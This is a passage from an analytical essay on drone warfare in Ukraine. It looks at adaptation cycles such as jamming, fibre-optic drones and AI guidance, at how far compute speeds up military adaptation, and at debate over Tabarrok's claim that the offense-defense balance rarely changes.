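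|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones as spotters, spring 2022 | Ukraine | A few months, until Russia began large-scale jamming |
| Portable jammers, 2023 | Whichever side was defending | About a year, until fibre-optic drones appeared |
| Fibre-optic drones in quantity, November 2024 | Russia | At least nine months |
| AI guidance near the target, 2025 | Ukraine, on small drones | Still ahead in early 2026 |

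Defence against drones that use fibre-optic cables or onboard guidance has become more physical. The Atlantic Council's list of countermeasures to fibre-optic drones includes shotguns, barriers, acoustic sensors and experimental AI detection. None of these has worked nearly as broadly as jamming did against radio-controlled drones.

### How long is a cycle?

Analysts usually describe the development cycle as short. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that development which normally takes years has taken weeks or even days in Ukraine. The drone specialist Samuel Bendett puts the cycle at two weeks to three months, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

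One recent exchange was within that range. In October 2025, Russia began sending armoured vehicles forward under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine switched many drones to thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. CEPA's account attributes the slowdown to the thermal cameras, but Russia also suffered 35,000 casualties that month, which may have slowed its advance too.

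Other changes took far longer. In November 2023, a Russian long-range drone carried a taped-on mobile-phone modem, probably to report where Ukrainian defences were. CSIS found that nearly all drones of that type carried a standard version by June 2025, 19 months later. Ukraine's interception rate peaked in May 2024, and a Russian technical report attributed this partly to the design of an antenna meant to resist jamming. Drones carried a better design by the following January, and new versions then appeared every two or three months.

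The figures of a few weeks therefore seem to cover the time it takes to build something that works, while an adaptation cycle also includes getting it to enough units to matter. By the share-of-time formula, if a side takes nine months to field a countermeasure that then works for three months, it is exposed 75% of the time, however quickly it built the prototype. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russia as the slower innovator but says it deploys in volume once an idea has been shown to work, which is how it gained the lead in fibre-optic drones.

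### What can compute speed up?

Most of the AI in the war shortens the time an army needs to strike, not the time it needs to adapt, so an army that uses it can still take months to counter a new kind of drone. Software that searches drone footage and satellite images lets commanders choose targets in minutes instead of days, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Sweijs and colleagues report that one Ukrainian system detects about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week.

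Compute can speed up adaptation when the solution is software. Engineers can record an enemy signal and have a program work out how to disrupt it. The Ukrainian company Swarmer used data from more than 82,000 combat missions to train software that coordinates drones. Simulation can add practice flights, but it can reproduce only the jamming that engineers have recorded or thought of. For ground robots, even collecting useful data is hard because fighting constantly changes the terrain.

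A large data centre can train a guidance model, but the drone has to run it on a small, cheap computer. Kostiuk and colleagues find that simple image-tracking currently works better than more complex AI in the last seconds of an attack, because it is fast and needs no expensive hardware. Teams also have to tune each guidance system to a particular type of drone and can't swap it in the field. So armed forces may have to wait for new equipment before they can use better AI.

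More compute barely shortens the time it takes to produce drones, just as it barely shortens the hospital's week of testing each e-mail filter. Even so, the Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine's production rose from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Ukraine and Russia both depend on Chinese motors, magnets, batteries and chips. The Moscow Times (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that China had stopped exporting drones to Ukraine while still supplying Russia.

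Soldiers also have to learn to use each new system, and Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that Ukraine hasn't been able to shorten its training cycles. Ukraine's jamming units are also harder to coordinate than Russia's because they are less centralised, and a jammer can cut off its own side's drones. The correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that the way to stay ahead is close contact between developers and front-line soldiers, which doesn't require much compute.

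### What would equal compute between states equalise?

If the United States and China had equal compute, they could train models of similar size, search for flaws in each other's software equally hard, and run the same number of war simulations. Equal compute would therefore remove some real advantages, particularly in cyber operations. But a country's total compute includes chips that serve shoppers and office workers, so equal totals wouldn't guarantee equal compute for the two armed forces.

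Equal compute also would not give them equal factories. Suppose one state has three million drones and the other has one million, and better software raises the share that hit their targets to 40% on both sides. The larger force would score 1.2 million hits and the smaller 400,000. The smaller force could not match that total through better software alone, because it would score only one million hits even if every drone hit its target.

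Armed forces with equal compute would also differ in their battlefield data. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that NATO could fall behind because Russia and China are systematically collecting data from the war to train their models. A state with as many chips as its rival but no such data would have to learn from exercises and whatever its allies shared.

Some advantages come from a third party's decision. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War reported that the block was reducing Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. More compute wouldn't have restored their access, though Russia began looking for substitutes.

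### Does the balance ever change much?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that new technology seldom gives attack or defence a lasting advantage. He points out that war deaths per head show almost no trend from 1400 to 2013, even though gunpowder armies gave way to tanks and aircraft. Compute has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet.

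His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore helps and threatens both sides.

The argument is stronger if threatened parties can spend more. Suppose $10,000 of drones could sink a ship worth $2 billion. The owner would buy any defence that worked and cost less than the losses it prevented. The main effect of the new weapon would then be higher defence spending rather than continued ship losses.

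In a reply to Tabarrok, Ben Stewart objected that technology has often shifted the balance between attack and defence. Castles favoured defence until cannon could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured it again in the First World War. He also thinks war deaths are a poor measure, since many other things affect them. The writer Gwern added that the historical record can't show the danger of weapons that states could have built but didn't, such as far larger nuclear bombs.

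Tabarrok's explanation also concerns the balance of power between two sides, which can stay the same while attacks become more successful. If a new weapon raises both countries' success rate from 20% to 60%, neither gains an advantage, but each suffers three times as many successful attacks. Something like this happened in Ukraine, where both armies adopted attack drones and the share of front-line casualties caused by drones rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 70% in 2025. F(D, D), the attacker's success at equal compute, can therefore rise even if Tabarrok is right.

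His point does weaken the assumption that attack and defence have equal budgets. Suppose two states have 100 units of compute each and both use 60 for attack and 40 for defence. Each state's 60 units of attack then face the other's 40 units of defence. Wei Dai, who also replied, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon isn't also a defender. Such an attacker could use all 100 units for attack against the same 40 units of defence.

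Militaries also change their budgets in response to threats. In the ground-invasion example, when each side has 2 units, 1.2 units get through. If the defender grows to 5 units, nothing gets through, whether or not the attacker grows too. The warship benefits less from extra spending because it needs three interceptors for each extra missile just to keep the number of hits steady. Interceptors can also be expensive. Sweijs and colleagues report that the rockets used against Russian decoy drones over Poland in 2025 cost $1.2 million each.

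A threatened party can't always afford to spend more, either. Ukraine had strong reason to, but Kostiuk and colleagues report that its government had the money to buy only about a third of what its arms industry could make.
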